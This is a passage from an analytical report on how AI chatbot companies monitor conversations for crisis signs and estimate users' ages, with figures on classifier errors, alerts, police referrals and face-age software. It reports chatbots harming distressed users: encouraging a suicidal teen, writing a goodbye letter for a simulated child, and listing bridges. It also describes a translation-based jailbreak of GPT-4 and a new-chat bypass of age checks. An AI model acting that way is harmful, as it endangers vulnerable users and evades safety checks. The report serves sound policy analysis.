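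Checking whether the monitor works creates a similar tension. Akpinar and colleagues suggest testing detectors on synthetic and published conversations, so that employees don't have to read users' chats routinely. But the linear classifier's precision was 66% on the examples from Moore's team and about 38% on Replika. Because results on one set of conversations don't reliably predict results on another, a company has to look at some of its own users' conversations to know how often its flags are wrong.

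### From risk factor to harm

Nobody has yet shown that users whose chatbots are flagged more often come to more harm. Akpinar and colleagues say that testing this requires a separate study that follows users over time. Their own tests measured how well the detectors recognise eight behaviours, and the argument that those behaviours are dangerous is based on earlier research and individual tragedies.

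The closest evidence is a correlation in the chat logs. After either side sent a message expressing romantic interest, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average. But a user who is already attached will both invite such messages and stay longer, and a long conversation isn't in itself harmful. Everyone in the study also reported harm, so it has no unharmed users for comparison. Many Replika users may hear every day that their companion loves them without being harmed by it.

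A better study would recruit volunteers, measure their mental health at the start, count the flags in their conversations for several months, and then have someone who hasn't seen the flags measure their mental health again. Ideally, it would also randomly give half of them a chatbot trained not to claim feelings or plead for company. The researchers would need every participant's consent to collect health information, but if the flags predicted harm, a company could then use them without collecting that information from everyone else.

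## Recognising a crisis in what the user writes

The chatbot's reply "please do, my sweet king" is alarming only to a reader who knows that Sewell Setzer had apparently just hinted at suicide. A monitor can detect that hint only by reading the user's messages, and the labels it then assigns describe the user as well as the text.

### From labelled examples to a helpline

A crisis classifier, like the classifiers for replies, learns from examples. Someone first has to define what counts as a crisis. The definition might include a stated plan and a goodbye message, but exclude song lyrics and "this homework is killing me". People then label thousands of messages by that definition, and the classifier learns which features of a text go with which label. The most useful examples are near misses, messages that resemble a crisis but aren't one, because a classifier trained only on despair and small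 talk will tend to flag crime fiction too.

Experts don't always agree on such labels. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians who graded ChatGPT's replies to people in distress agreed only 71 to 77% of the time. They were grading replies rather than users' messages, but they seem unlikely to agree much more often on whether someone who writes "I can't do this any more" is talking about quitting a job or about suicide.

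The trained classifier gives each new message a probability, and its operator has to decide how high a probability is high enough. That depends on the response. Let p be the probability that the user is in crisis, b the good that the response does for someone who is, and c the harm it does to someone who isn't. The response is worth making when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × c, which means:

p > c ÷ (b + c)

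Nobody knows the real values, but suppose an unnecessary helpline banner does one unit of harm, mostly annoyance, and a necessary one does fifty units of good. Showing the banner then does more good than harm, on average, when the chance that the user is in crisis is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. If an unnecessary police visit does as much harm as a necessary one does good, the threshold is 50%. A company can use the same classifier for both responses, but it needs a different threshold for each.

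Anthropic describes its classifier as a small model that scans active conversations on Claude.ai and flags possible suicidal thoughts, as well as fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. Its published self-harm protocol also includes people who want advice on helping someone else. So when a banner appears beside a short story about suicide, the classifier is working as Anthropic intended.

The banner offers helplines in the user's own country by phone, text or chat. They come from ThroughLine, which keeps a directory of checked services in more than 170 countries. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, users can dismiss the banner for about two hours, their account isn't penalised whether or not they seek help, and Anthropic doesn't send the conversation to the helpline. Anthropic says it would rather offer help to people who don't need it than miss someone who does,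 which amounts to choosing a low threshold for showing the banner.

### How many people, and how many mistakes

OpenAI's estimates from October 2025 are the best public evidence of how often chatbot users show signs of a crisis.

| Sign | Share of users in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

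One person can appear in several rows. In the first row, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The figure of 1.2 million people a week therefore leaves out everyone who only hinted at suicidal thoughts. The figures are more than a year old. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) still used them in September, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published newer ones.

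OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such estimates a lot. A classifier flags false cases along with real ones, so anyone who wants to count the real ones has to correct for its mistakes:

share in crisis = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a classifier with 90% recall flags 1.13% of users. If its false-alarm rate is 1%, about 0.15% of users are in crisis. That share rises to 0.26% if the false-alarm rate is 0.9%, and falls to 0.03% if it is 1.1%. A difference in the false-alarm rate too small to notice in a laboratory test could therefore change the estimate by a factor of about eight. OpenAI doesn't give the recall or the false-alarm rate behind its own figures.

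The same rarity makes individual flags unreliable. In the earlier example of a million users, a classifier with 90% recall found 1,350 people in crisis and wrongly flagged 9,985 others, so about 12% of its flags were right. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

A precision of 12% is good enough for a banner, because the people flagged by mistake, about 10,000 of them, only see a phone number they didn't need. But if the million users were teenagers and every flag sent a message to a parent, nearly 10,000 families would be frightened about a child who was in no danger. Some of those children would be punished, and others would learn never to type such things again. If every flag sent the police, officers would make more than seven unnecessary visits for each necessary one.

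Human review can raise the share of flags that are correct. Suppose reviewers confirm 90% of the correct flags and let through only 5% of the wrong ones. That leaves 1,215 correct flags and 499 wrong ones, so 71% are right. But strangers have now read the private conversations of 11,335 people, most of whom were not in crisis, and recall has fallen from 90% to 81%. With ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, reviewers would have to read about nine million conversations a week. At five minutes each, that would take about 19,000 full-time reviewers. OpenAI says a small team reviews possible alerts to a user's chosen contact, so it must either set a much higher threshold for review or review only the few users who have chosen a contact.

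These sums count each user once a week, but a classifier that scores every message has many more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary messages at random, someone who sent 50 of them a week would have a 39% chance of at least one false flag. To reduce that chance to 1%, the classifier could wrongly flag only one ordinary message in 5,000. Real mistakes aren't random, and the crime novelist would be wrongly flagged far more often than most users.

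### From one message to the whole account

A monitor can examine anything from a single message to a user's entire history. Saltz and Leibowicz distinguish five levels, the last of which covers information from outside the chatbot. The examples here are invented.

| What the monitor examines | What it could catch | What the company has to keep |
|---|---|---|
| One message | "I want to kill myself" | Nothing after the reply |
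| One conversation | An hour about being a burden, then a question about painkillers | The conversation while it is open |
| Several conversations | Despair on Monday, the painkiller question in a new chat on Wednesday | Notes or transcripts for days or weeks |
| The whole account | Chats that drift from noon to 4 a.m. over a winter, with fewer and fewer mentions of friends | Months of history |
| Outside signals | An email from a worried sister | A link between the account and a named person |

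Slower deterioration shows up only further down the table, where the stored material also looks more and more like a health file.

A monitor can follow a conversation without storing much. One simple design is a running score, in which each new message adds its own score to 90% of the previous total:

new total = 0.9 × old total + score of the latest message

If every message scores 0.3, no single message is alarming, but the total passes 2 at the eleventh. An alarm set at 2 would catch a gradual decline that a single-message classifier would miss. The software stores only the total and can delete it when the conversation ends. If the company instead saves the total to the user's account and resumes from it the next week, it has a running estimate of how suicidal that person is.

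OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT uses them in later conversations when they are relevant to a serious risk of suicide, self-harm or violence. OpenAI says that it keeps them for a limited time and doesn't use them as general memory.

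In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. These results are encouraging, but it's hard to judge how much so without the starting rates. A 39% improvement could take a model from 20% to 28%, or from 70% to 97%. OpenAI also found no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes in everyday chats, which suggests that the notes don't make ChatGPT noticeably more cautious with other users.

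The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. Some evidently contain mistakes, which here means false statements about whether somebody is suicidal. OpenAI doesn't say how long the "limited time" is, or whether users can read and correct the notes about them.

For threats of violence, OpenAI's reviewers already consider the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant patterns of behaviour over time, according to the company's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026).

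### Who finds out

The possible responses to a flag also differ in how much they disclose, and to whom.

| Response | Who learns something | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Helpline banner | The user | That the software noticed |
| Changed reply | The user | Perhaps nothing |
| Human review | A reviewer | What the user wrote |
| Parental alert | A linked parent | The kind of danger, without the conversation |
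| Trusted contact | An adult the user chose | That self-harm came up |
| Emergency referral | Police or an ambulance service | Who and where the user is, and why |

Changing the chatbot's reply can do a lot of good without disclosing anything to outsiders. In September 2025, OpenAI began passing some conversations with signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models, which it said followed safety guidelines more consistently (Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025)). The next month, it estimated that an update had cut the share of replies that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80% in real use. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations found a smaller improvement, with 39 to 52% fewer undesirable replies. Extra care needn't inconvenience other users much, either. In Anthropic's December 2025 tests, Claude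 models refused fewer than one in 1,000 harmless requests on subjects such as suicide prevention research. The nurse's question about overdoses is harder to judge because nothing in its wording shows that it is harmless.

Parental alerts are the most contested response. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that a parent and a teenager can link their accounts. The parent may then receive an alert about a serious self-harm concern or signs of disordered eating, but trained reviewers check both kinds of concern first. The alert describes the type of danger and does not include any of the conversation. Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, though the parent is told if the teenager does so.

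Leaving the conversation out of alerts protects the teenager's privacy, but a parent then can't tell whether the teenager wrote a suicide plan or a short story. A sensible parent will ask, but a violent one may not, and a teenager who confided in ChatGPT because home was unsafe could be worse off after a correct alert than after no alert. When it launched the alerts, OpenAI said in *Introducing parental controls* that it preferred a false alarm to staying silent. That preference is reasonable in most families, but the case for a low-threshold banner is different, because a banner shown by mistake does almost no harm.

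The failures reported so far are missing alerts. The Youth AI Safety Institute's newly linked test accounts produced none, which OpenAI attributed to a delay of a few hours after linking. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) summarises a later test with a similar result by the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaigning nonprofit. Its testers posed as children in crisis. ChatGPT wrote a "final goodbye" letter for a simulated 13-year-old, and in almost all cases parents received no alert. The summary doesn't give the number of accounts or how long they had been linked, so the same delay could explain this result.

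In May 2026, OpenAI added an opt-in version for adults, described in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). A user names one adult, who has a week to accept. If the monitor later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation. Reviewers then look at the case and aim to finish within an hour. If they agree that it is serious, the contact gets a brief message without any chat details.

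Warning the user first is a good feature of this design because it gives someone who was writing fiction a chance to say so, and someone in real trouble a chance to make the call themselves. OpenAI's page on parental controls describes no such warning for teenagers.

### When companies call the police

In August 2025, OpenAI's policy allowed it to tell the police about imminent threats to other people but not about self-harm, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. Saltz and Leibowicz, who quote the policy, knew of no company that referred suicidal users to the police as of February 2026.

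OpenAI has loosened its criteria for referring users to the police over possible violence. In June 2025 its automated system flagged the account of a user who later carried out an attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Human reviewers banned the account but didn't tell the police, because they saw no credible and imminent plan. In a February 2026 letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI's O'Leary (2026) wrote that the company had made its criteria more flexible in the preceding months, because a user may never state a target, a method and a time, and that it would now refer the same account to the police. OpenAI also found that the attacker had opened a second account after the ban.

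This case is a reason not to judge the whole system by its classifier, because the decision that mattered came after the software had found the account. The Raines allege that the software also found their son's messages.

*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no earlier figure, so it isn't clear how much difference the looser criteria have made. Since July, OpenAI has also told linked parents when it closes a teenager's account over violence. In October, it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end chats in which a user seems fixated on violence, and that the company might suspend accounts where this happens repeatedly.

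Under the policy it published in April 2026, OpenAI still responds to self-harm with crisis resources and alerts to families or contacts, and refers cases to the police only for harm to others. But when it introduced parental controls in the autumn of 2025, OpenAI had said it was working out when to contact emergency services if a teenager's life was in danger and it couldn't reach a parent. On its current help page, it lists no such step and tells parents to call emergency services themselves.

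Danger to oneself and danger to others can't always be clearly separated. A man who writes that he will kill his family and then himself is plainly a danger to others, but a woman who plans to crash her car may not have thought about the danger to other drivers.

Anthropic's published response to a flag is to show the banner, and Claude itself also encourages the user to seek human support. When another user or an outsider reports a concern, Anthropic has internal procedures to assess how specific and imminent the risk is, but the protocol does not specify whom Anthropic would contact.

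The other large companies had published less by February 2026, when Saltz and Leibowicz compared them. Google redirected users to crisis resources. Meta gave developers a safety classifier with a category for suicide and self-harm and left them to decide how to respond. xAI prohibited its chatbot, Grok, from promoting self-harm, but the chatbot reportedly offered crisis resources inconsistently. DeepSeek's terms of use didn't mention the subject.

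### Hints and other languages

Classifiers work best when users say explicitly that they are in crisis. Moen (2026), in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, a review of published tests by the maker of a mental health app, describes one in which GPT-4o listed tall bridges for a user who had just lost their job. Neither losing a job nor asking about bridges is alarming alone. A classifier sensitive enough to connect the two will also flag some users who only want to go sightseeing, so better recall on hints usually means lower precision.

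Moen describes another test in which a consumer health chatbot showed its crisis banner in only 4 of 14 invented cases of suicidal thinking. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 8% to 58%, but even 58% would be poor for a response that takes so little to provide.

Saltz and Leibowicz list subtler signs, such as more frequent use of personal pronouns and emotional words. These might help a classifier compare a person's writing now with their writing last month, but they are nearly useless in a single message, since people write "I" for many reasons. Using them well would require a history of the person's writing, which a privacy-minded company would rather not keep.

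A classifier trained to detect sadness would have trouble recognising mania, because a manic person can sound happy. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of someone who has gone two nights without sleep and cheerfully says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT might miss the danger, or encourage the idea by treating it as interesting.

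There is less evidence on languages other than English, though most of the need lies outside the English-speaking world. Saltz and Leibowicz cite the World Health Organization's figure that 73% of people who die by suicide live in low- and middle-income countries, yet their primer concentrates on English because most of the available research does. In 2023, Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues at Brown University got GPT-4 to answer 79% of harmful requests by trying translations into several languages with little text online, such as Zulu, compared with about 1% in English. A crisis classifier that has seen few examples in Zulu is likely to have a similar weakness, although GPT-4 is long out of date and the experiment tested whether it refused requests, not whether it noticed despair.

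Idioms cause both false alarms and missed crises. Many languages have casual phrases about dying of hunger or embarrassment, which will set off false alarms when translated literally. An expression of despair that every native speaker recognises may also sound harmless in English. A company can at least measure these errors without profiling anyone, because the language is visible in the message. It could have native-speaking clinicians write test messages in each language, then publish its system's recall for each language.

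### Keeping little

A flag doesn't have to be kept after the conversation ends. The classifier can score the message in temporary memory, trigger a banner or a gentler reply, and write nothing to the account. Anthropic's banner also requires a record, kept for two hours, that it has already appeared. This could be a timestamp stored in the user's own browser, with no reason attached. Anthropic doesn't say how it keeps this record or how long it keeps the classifier's scores.

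Detection on the user's device goes further, because the company would never receive the flag. A small classifier inside the app would read the message as the user typed it and show a helpline from a list already on the phone. Apple has used a similar design since 2021 to detect nudity in pictures that children send or receive in its Messages app. The phone blurs the picture, and Apple learns nothing about it. Apple originally planned to alert the parents of younger children too, but dropped the idea after critics warned that it could endanger some children.

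On-device detection would add less privacy for a chatbot than for Messages. Apple can't read encrypted messages, whereas a chatbot company usually has to receive the user's words to answer them. If it keeps the conversation, it can run a classifier over the text later. On-device detection protects users fully only when the chatbot also runs on the device or the company deletes the conversation. The classifier also has to be small enough to run on a cheap phone, and people who want to avoid detection can inspect it to find out which words trigger it.

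A company that stores no flags still needs to know whether its monitor works. It can keep counts without identifiers, recording for example that it showed 400 banners in Portuguese on Tuesday and that 30 of them led someone to open a helpline. A sudden fall to 40 banners could reveal a broken classifier. But these counts can't distinguish forty people flagged once from one person flagged forty times, or show what happened to any of them. They also can't support parental alerts, which have to reach a particular parent about a particular child. Designs that store the least data therefore suit the mildest responses, such as showing a banner.

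### Remembering and forgetting

A record of past crises can help a chatbot interpret an ambiguous message, which is a better reason to keep one than the usual argument that past behaviour predicts risk. Clinical research supports that argument only modestly, because even the best predictors are of little use for judging an individual's risk. A note from the first chat might have stopped Claude from answering the Common Sense Media testers' question about harmful substances in the second, without anyone having to predict what the user would do. OpenAI's results with safety summaries suggest that such notes do help.

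There are also good reasons to forget. Suicidal thoughts can rise and fall within hours, so an old note may describe a crisis that has passed. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that memory can also carry delusions from one conversation to the next. Other people can also ask for whatever a company stores. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, plus 28 emergency requests. These numbers are small for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but they may not reassure someone deciding whether to type "I hurt myself again".

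The two cases conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different lengths of time. A note from Monday helps with Wednesday's question about painkillers. By the following spring, it adds little to clinicians' weak predictions, but a leak would do just as much damage. A note that expires after a few days would probably keep most of the benefit. OpenAI could check this by repeating its tests with notes that expire after a day, a week and a month, and publishing the results.

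Users can also decide what a chatbot should remember. Psychiatric patients in some countries can write an advance directive while they are well, stating how they want to be treated in a crisis. A chatbot's memory could hold something similar, such as "if I start talking about not sleeping, tell me to ring my brother". The man in mania would have to write that instruction in March, when he might well accept it, because he might resent it in April. Anthropic's banner also links to a safety plan from the nonprofit Koko, in which people list their own warning signs and the people they can call. The plan takes about five minutes and needs no account, and Koko does not see the user's conversations with Claude.

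Trusted Contact is based on the same idea, and people who have lived through suicidal crises seem to want it. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs support groups for them, told NPR that members of her focus groups had asked for a way to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. But few users may know it exists. NPR's reporter had never seen it mentioned, a colleague who opened a new account wasn't told about it, and ChatGPT's voice mode at first suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI said adoption was "good" but gave no numbers.

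Even a well-advertised feature would miss many of the people most at risk, and the middle of a crisis is the worst time to ask them to name a contact. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that seriously suicidal people often believe they are a burden, and that those who have never told anyone may be reluctant to name a contact.

Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, would ideally offer the feature to all users before any emergency, much as a doctor's office asks every patient for an emergency contact. This would also be better for privacy, because a list of users who have named a contact is sensitive if only people with a history of crises sign up, but reveals nothing about their health if nearly everyone names one when opening an account.

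## Estimating age from behaviour or a face

When someone opens a chatbot account, the company usually asks for basic information such as a date of birth. An honest answer would identify the 13-year-old in the diet example as a child. But a child who wants the adult version can easily enter a false year, so some companies now look for other evidence of age.

### Four kinds of evidence

*Age assurance* means any method of establishing a user's age or age band. The terminology is not yet settled. OpenAI calls its system "age prediction", while Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* calls it "age inference" and likens it to YouTube's software, which infers age from what people do on the site. The methods fall into four kinds.

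| Method | What the user provides | What the checker learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | A date of birth or a ticked box | The age the user claims | Children can lie |
| Inference | Nothing extra | Habits, interests and a guess at age | A new account has little history |
| Estimation | A picture of their face | A face and a guess at age | Errors of several years |
| Verification | An identity document, often with a selfie to match it | Name, face and exact date of birth | Some people have no document |

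Inference requires no action from the user, which makes it the most convenient check after declaration, but it can involve studying someone's behaviour for months.

### ChatGPT's age prediction

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026. *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 2026) lists the signals as the age of the account, the times of day when someone is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also mentions the general topics that people talk about. OpenAI doesn't explain how much weight each signal gets, or how closely the software has to read a conversation to find its topics.

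The prediction can override a stated date of birth, and it can change. If a new prediction suggests that an adult account belongs to someone under 18, ChatGPT moves the account into ChatGPT for Teens and sends the user an email and a prompt to verify their age. The account keeps working in the meantime, but with no romantic role-play or advertisements, and with less violent content and less material that promotes unhealthy dieting. Users can see their age category in the settings but can't edit it.

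An adult who wants to leave teen mode must verify their age through Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. The document must show the user's name, photo and date of birth, but the user may cover the document number. Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days. OpenAI says it receives only a date of birth or an age prediction, never the selfie or document. Around the launch, TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that Persona passed back a yes or no, so OpenAI may now receive more than it did at first.

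OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once Persona has confirmed it. An adult can therefore end the ongoing analysis of their habits by submitting a selfie or passport once. Someone who expects to use ChatGPT for years might reasonably prefer this. Others find it worse than the prediction, and TechRadar quotes a Reddit user who would rather delete their account than send a selfie.

Not everyone can make this trade, however, because the age-verification button doesn't appear in the settings of accounts that ChatGPT already treats as adult. A correctly classified adult may therefore have no way to end the predictions, apart from emailing OpenAI to object.

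### Claude's age limit

Anthropic doesn't allow anyone under 18 to use Claude, its consumer chatbot. Users have to confirm that they are adults when they sign up. If someone later says in a conversation that they are under 18, a classifier flags this for review, and Anthropic disables the account if it confirms that the user is a minor. In December 2025 the company said it was developing a second classifier for subtler signs of youth. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* says that the company disables accounts "based on indicators of minor activity", but not whether the second classifier is now in use.

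A user who has lost an account this way can appeal through Yoti, another age-checking company. Yoti accepts a selfie, an identity document or an "over 18" confirmation from its own app. It deletes the images and personal data as soon as it has checked the age, and tells Anthropic only whether the user passed. In principle this is better for privacy than OpenAI's arrangement, because Anthropic doesn't learn a date of birth and an adult who chooses the selfie doesn't have to give a name. Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* reports that since June 2026 Anthropic's privacy policy has also allowed it to demand a government document "in certain circumstances".

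Mistaking an adult for a teenager has worse consequences for the user on Claude than on ChatGPT. ChatGPT becomes more cautious with them, while Anthropic cuts off their access until Yoti confirms they are an adult. A teenager who loses access may move to a chatbot with weaker safeguards.

Claude also checks ages within conversations, for instance when the talk turns to sex or relationships. Common Sense Media found in March 2026 that these checks didn't appear consistently and that a user could get past them by starting a new chat.

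### Errors in reading faces

Selfie checks are the best measured of these methods because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs an ongoing public test of the software. Developers submit prototypes, and NIST runs them on about eleven million photographs of people whose true ages it knows. The photographs come from visa applications, immigration offices, border crossings and police arrests (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*).

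In the results up to August 2025, the average error for people aged 18 to 24 in the immigration office photos was 2.2 years for the best program, 3.3 years for Yoti's newest entry and 5.9 years for the worst program. Errors this large make the software useless for checking whether someone has turned 18, because it will mistake many 16-year-olds for adults.

The usual solution is a buffer, where the checker accepts anyone who looks at least 25 and asks everyone else for more evidence, as many shops do when they sell alcohol. The table shows the share of people at each age whom two of the programs judged to be 25 or over.

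| True age | Regula | Yoti |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 15 | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| 16 | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| 17 | 2.4% | 6.7% |
| 18 | 4.0% | 8.7% |
| 20 | 12.0% | 24.2% |

Few minors get through, and most of those who do are nearly adults. But with Regula's program, 88% of 20-year-olds would also fail the selfie check and have to prove their age another way, probably with a document. Raising the threshold to 28 would stop most of the remaining minors but would also make more people in their late twenties fail.

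These averages hide large differences by sex and by region of birth, which NIST uses as a stand-in for ethnicity. Yoti's program estimated that 11% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa were 25 or over, compared with about 1% of boys the same age from the same region. For girls and boys born in East Asia the figures were 12% and 2%, and for those born in Eastern Europe 5% and 0.6%. Regula's program did better overall, but it still passed about 7% of the East African girls, compared with almost none of the boys. If a chatbot company relied on either program, girls would be more likely than boys to be wrongly given the adult version, and girls from some backgrounds much more likely.

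The gaps may be closing. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the newest programs in the May 2026 results made smaller errors and differed less between groups. It gives 1.7% as the lowest rate of wrongly accepted minors at an age threshold of 25. Several programs had lower averages in 2025, so the new figure probably comes from a different set of photos or a harder group.

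We can't tell from these numbers exactly how often Persona or Yoti makes a mistake with a chatbot user. Persona isn't among the developers in the 2025 results, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says what threshold its checker applies. Officials took the photos NIST used, whereas a chatbot user might take a selfie in a dim bedroom. On the border photos, which are webcam pictures with worse lighting and angles, Yoti's average error rose from 3.3 to 4.3 years. NIST also didn't test make-up or disguises, or what happens when a teenager gets an older sister to take the selfie for her.

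### Errors in reading behaviour

There is no comparable public test of age prediction from behaviour. People usually quote a figure of about 12% for how often ChatGPT's system mistakes minors for adults. It comes from a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report on OpenAI's plan to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* summarises that report. The Decoder applies the rate to about 100 million weekly users under 18, which would put some 12 million of them in the adult version.

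OpenAI's own pages on age prediction give no error rate, and the 12% is hard to interpret alone. The system may have improved since March, and the figure leaves out adults wrongly placed in teen mode. A 12% miss rate might be impressive or poor depending on how many of them there are. TechRadar found complaints from such adults, including paying subscribers, but complaints don't show how common the error is.

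The Youth AI Safety Institute got a much worse result when it tested the system directly. Its testers registered accounts as 19-year-olds and then behaved like younger teenagers. Fowler reports that they sent about 1,000 prompts over a week, on topics such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never moved the accounts to teen mode, even after the testers wrote repeatedly that they were 13. It took the stated age into account in its answers, but nobody was asked to verify their age.

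If the system missed 12% of minors at random, it would miss two in a row only about once in 70 tries, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. More likely, the 12% rate doesn't apply to accounts this new. OpenAI's signals include patterns of use over time, and a week may be too short to show any. The adult testers may also have used the accounts at times typical of adults. Whatever the cause, the result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise in January to choose the safer version when it has incomplete information about someone's age.

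It also suggests that the chatbot and the age system don't share information. OpenAI says in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) that it automatically places people in teen mode if they state an age between 13 and 17. That evidently applies to an age entered at sign-up but, at least in these tests, not to one mentioned in conversation. Acting on the statement "I'm 13" would require much less information about the user than estimating their age from when they are awake.

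An invented example shows what such errors mean in practice. Take a million accounts, of which 10% belong to minors. Suppose the system misses 12% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. (The 5% is a guess, since nobody has published the real rate.)

| | Minors | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| In teen mode | 88,000 | 45,000 |
| In the adult version | 12,000 | 855,000 |

About a third of the people in teen mode are adults, even though the system classifies 95% of adults correctly, because the base rate of minors is low. If only 5% of the accounts belonged to minors, teen mode would hold 44,000 minors and 47,500 adults.

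Minors can also use the appeal, and it will wrongly accept some of them. Suppose all 88,000 minors in teen mode sent a selfie to a checker with a threshold of 25. Hanaoka and colleagues found that Yoti's program wrongly accepted 1.6% of minors, in an average that gives less weight to the youngest. At that rate, about 1,400 of the 88,000 would get into the adult version. They would then be recorded as confirmed adults, so no further predictions would catch the mistake.

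### Is it profiling?

Age prediction is profiling under the GDPR's definition, but people can still disagree about whether it is a kind worth objecting to.

The objection is that the system has to study everyone to find a minority. In the example, OpenAI examines the habits of 900,000 adults to find 100,000 minors, and it continues after estimating each user's age because the estimate can change. The label "under 18" reveals little about a person, but a record of their topics and waking hours could point to insomnia, unemployment or a new baby. A leak of many users' labels would still be dangerous.

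OpenAI said in September 2025 that it puts the safety of teenagers ahead of privacy and freedom when its principles conflict.

The defence of age prediction is that OpenAI already has the conversations and their timestamps, which it needs to run the service. The only new thing it has to keep is an age band, which is enough for teen mode because ChatGPT writes much the same to a 13-year-old as to a 17-year-old. Age also isn't one of the GDPR's special categories of data. Most importantly, prediction spares most adults a more intrusive check. If OpenAI demanded a selfie or document from every adult, Persona would handle submissions from 900,000 adults, compared with at most 45,000 under prediction.

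The defence is convincing if the company keeps only the age band and the alternative is a document check for everyone, which some lawmakers would like. OpenAI doesn't say whether it also stores the scores and signals behind each prediction. If it does, the defence is much weaker. Prediction is also more intrusive than treating all users with the same care, and it would be harder to defend if the alternative were a cryptographic proof that revealed only that someone is over 18.

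The case for predicting age is strongest for things that are fine for adults but bad for children, such as a strict diet. It is weakest for sycophancy and manipulation, because taking the same care with everyone has little downside for adults.

### What an age label leaves out

Even a perfect age label only determines which rules ChatGPT should follow. To detect harm, somebody still has to check whether the replies follow those rules and whether the user is in danger.

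Knowing a user's age isn't enough to detect harm reliably, as the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests of ChatGPT show. Its testers received four parental alerts, two on each of two accounts. The first account was registered to a 13-year-old and linked to a parent, so ChatGPT had the right age from the start. Over several weeks before teen mode launched, testers sent 990 prompts from it, 541 of which psychiatrists had judged serious enough to call for a crisis resource. The alerts came three hours and three days after the first serious message. On the second account, tested after the launch, 251 of 450 prompts were that serious, and both alerts arrived within an hour of the testers raising those subjects. Sending hundreds of crisis messages from one account is nothing like normal use, so the tests don't give a realistic rate of missed alerts.

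The age label also doesn't help most of the people in danger, such as the man in mania or the woman whose husband has just died, because they are adults. And it changes on a fixed date, regardless of how the user is doing. ChatGPT moves an account out of teen mode when a verified date of birth shows that the user has turned 18, even if she wrote about killing herself the night before.

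## Proving age without revealing identity

An adult who wants to leave ChatGPT's teen mode may have to show a passport to Persona, an identity-verification company. The passport reveals far more than whether the user is over 18, which is the only fact needed. Cryptographers have known for decades how to prove a fact like this without revealing anything else, and governments are starting to use their methods.

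### From the issuer to the chatbot

Most of these systems work in four steps:

1. An *issuer*, such as a bank or a government office, checks the person's age once and signs a digital statement of it, called a *credential*. The signature is a number that only the issuer can produce but anyone can check.
2. A *wallet*, an app on the person's phone, stores the credential. The issuer usually ties it to a secret key inside the phone, so that a copied file is useless elsewhere.
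3. The chatbot asks for proof that the user is over 18 and sends a random number. If the user agrees, the wallet builds a proof that includes this number, which stops anyone from recording the proof and replaying it later.
4. The chatbot checks the proof and notes "over 18" on the account.

The issuer learns who the person is, which a bank already knows, but not where they use the credential. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) counts this among the main benefits, because the issuer can't build a record of what someone does online. The chatbot company learns whether the person is old enough and perhaps which issuer signed the credential. The wallet handles the person's identity and the list of sites, so users have to trust that it doesn't send this information to anyone.

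A user who proves their age this way doesn't have to give the chatbot company a passport. The company still has the user's email address and conversations, so the user isn't anonymous to it.

### Asking a third party

In the simplest design, which doesn't use a wallet, a third party checks the user's identity document and tells the site whether the user is old enough, as Yoti does for Anthropic. The site learns very little, but the third party may see both the document and the name of the site. If it kept records, it could list everyone who had used it to prove their age to a pornography site or a companion app.

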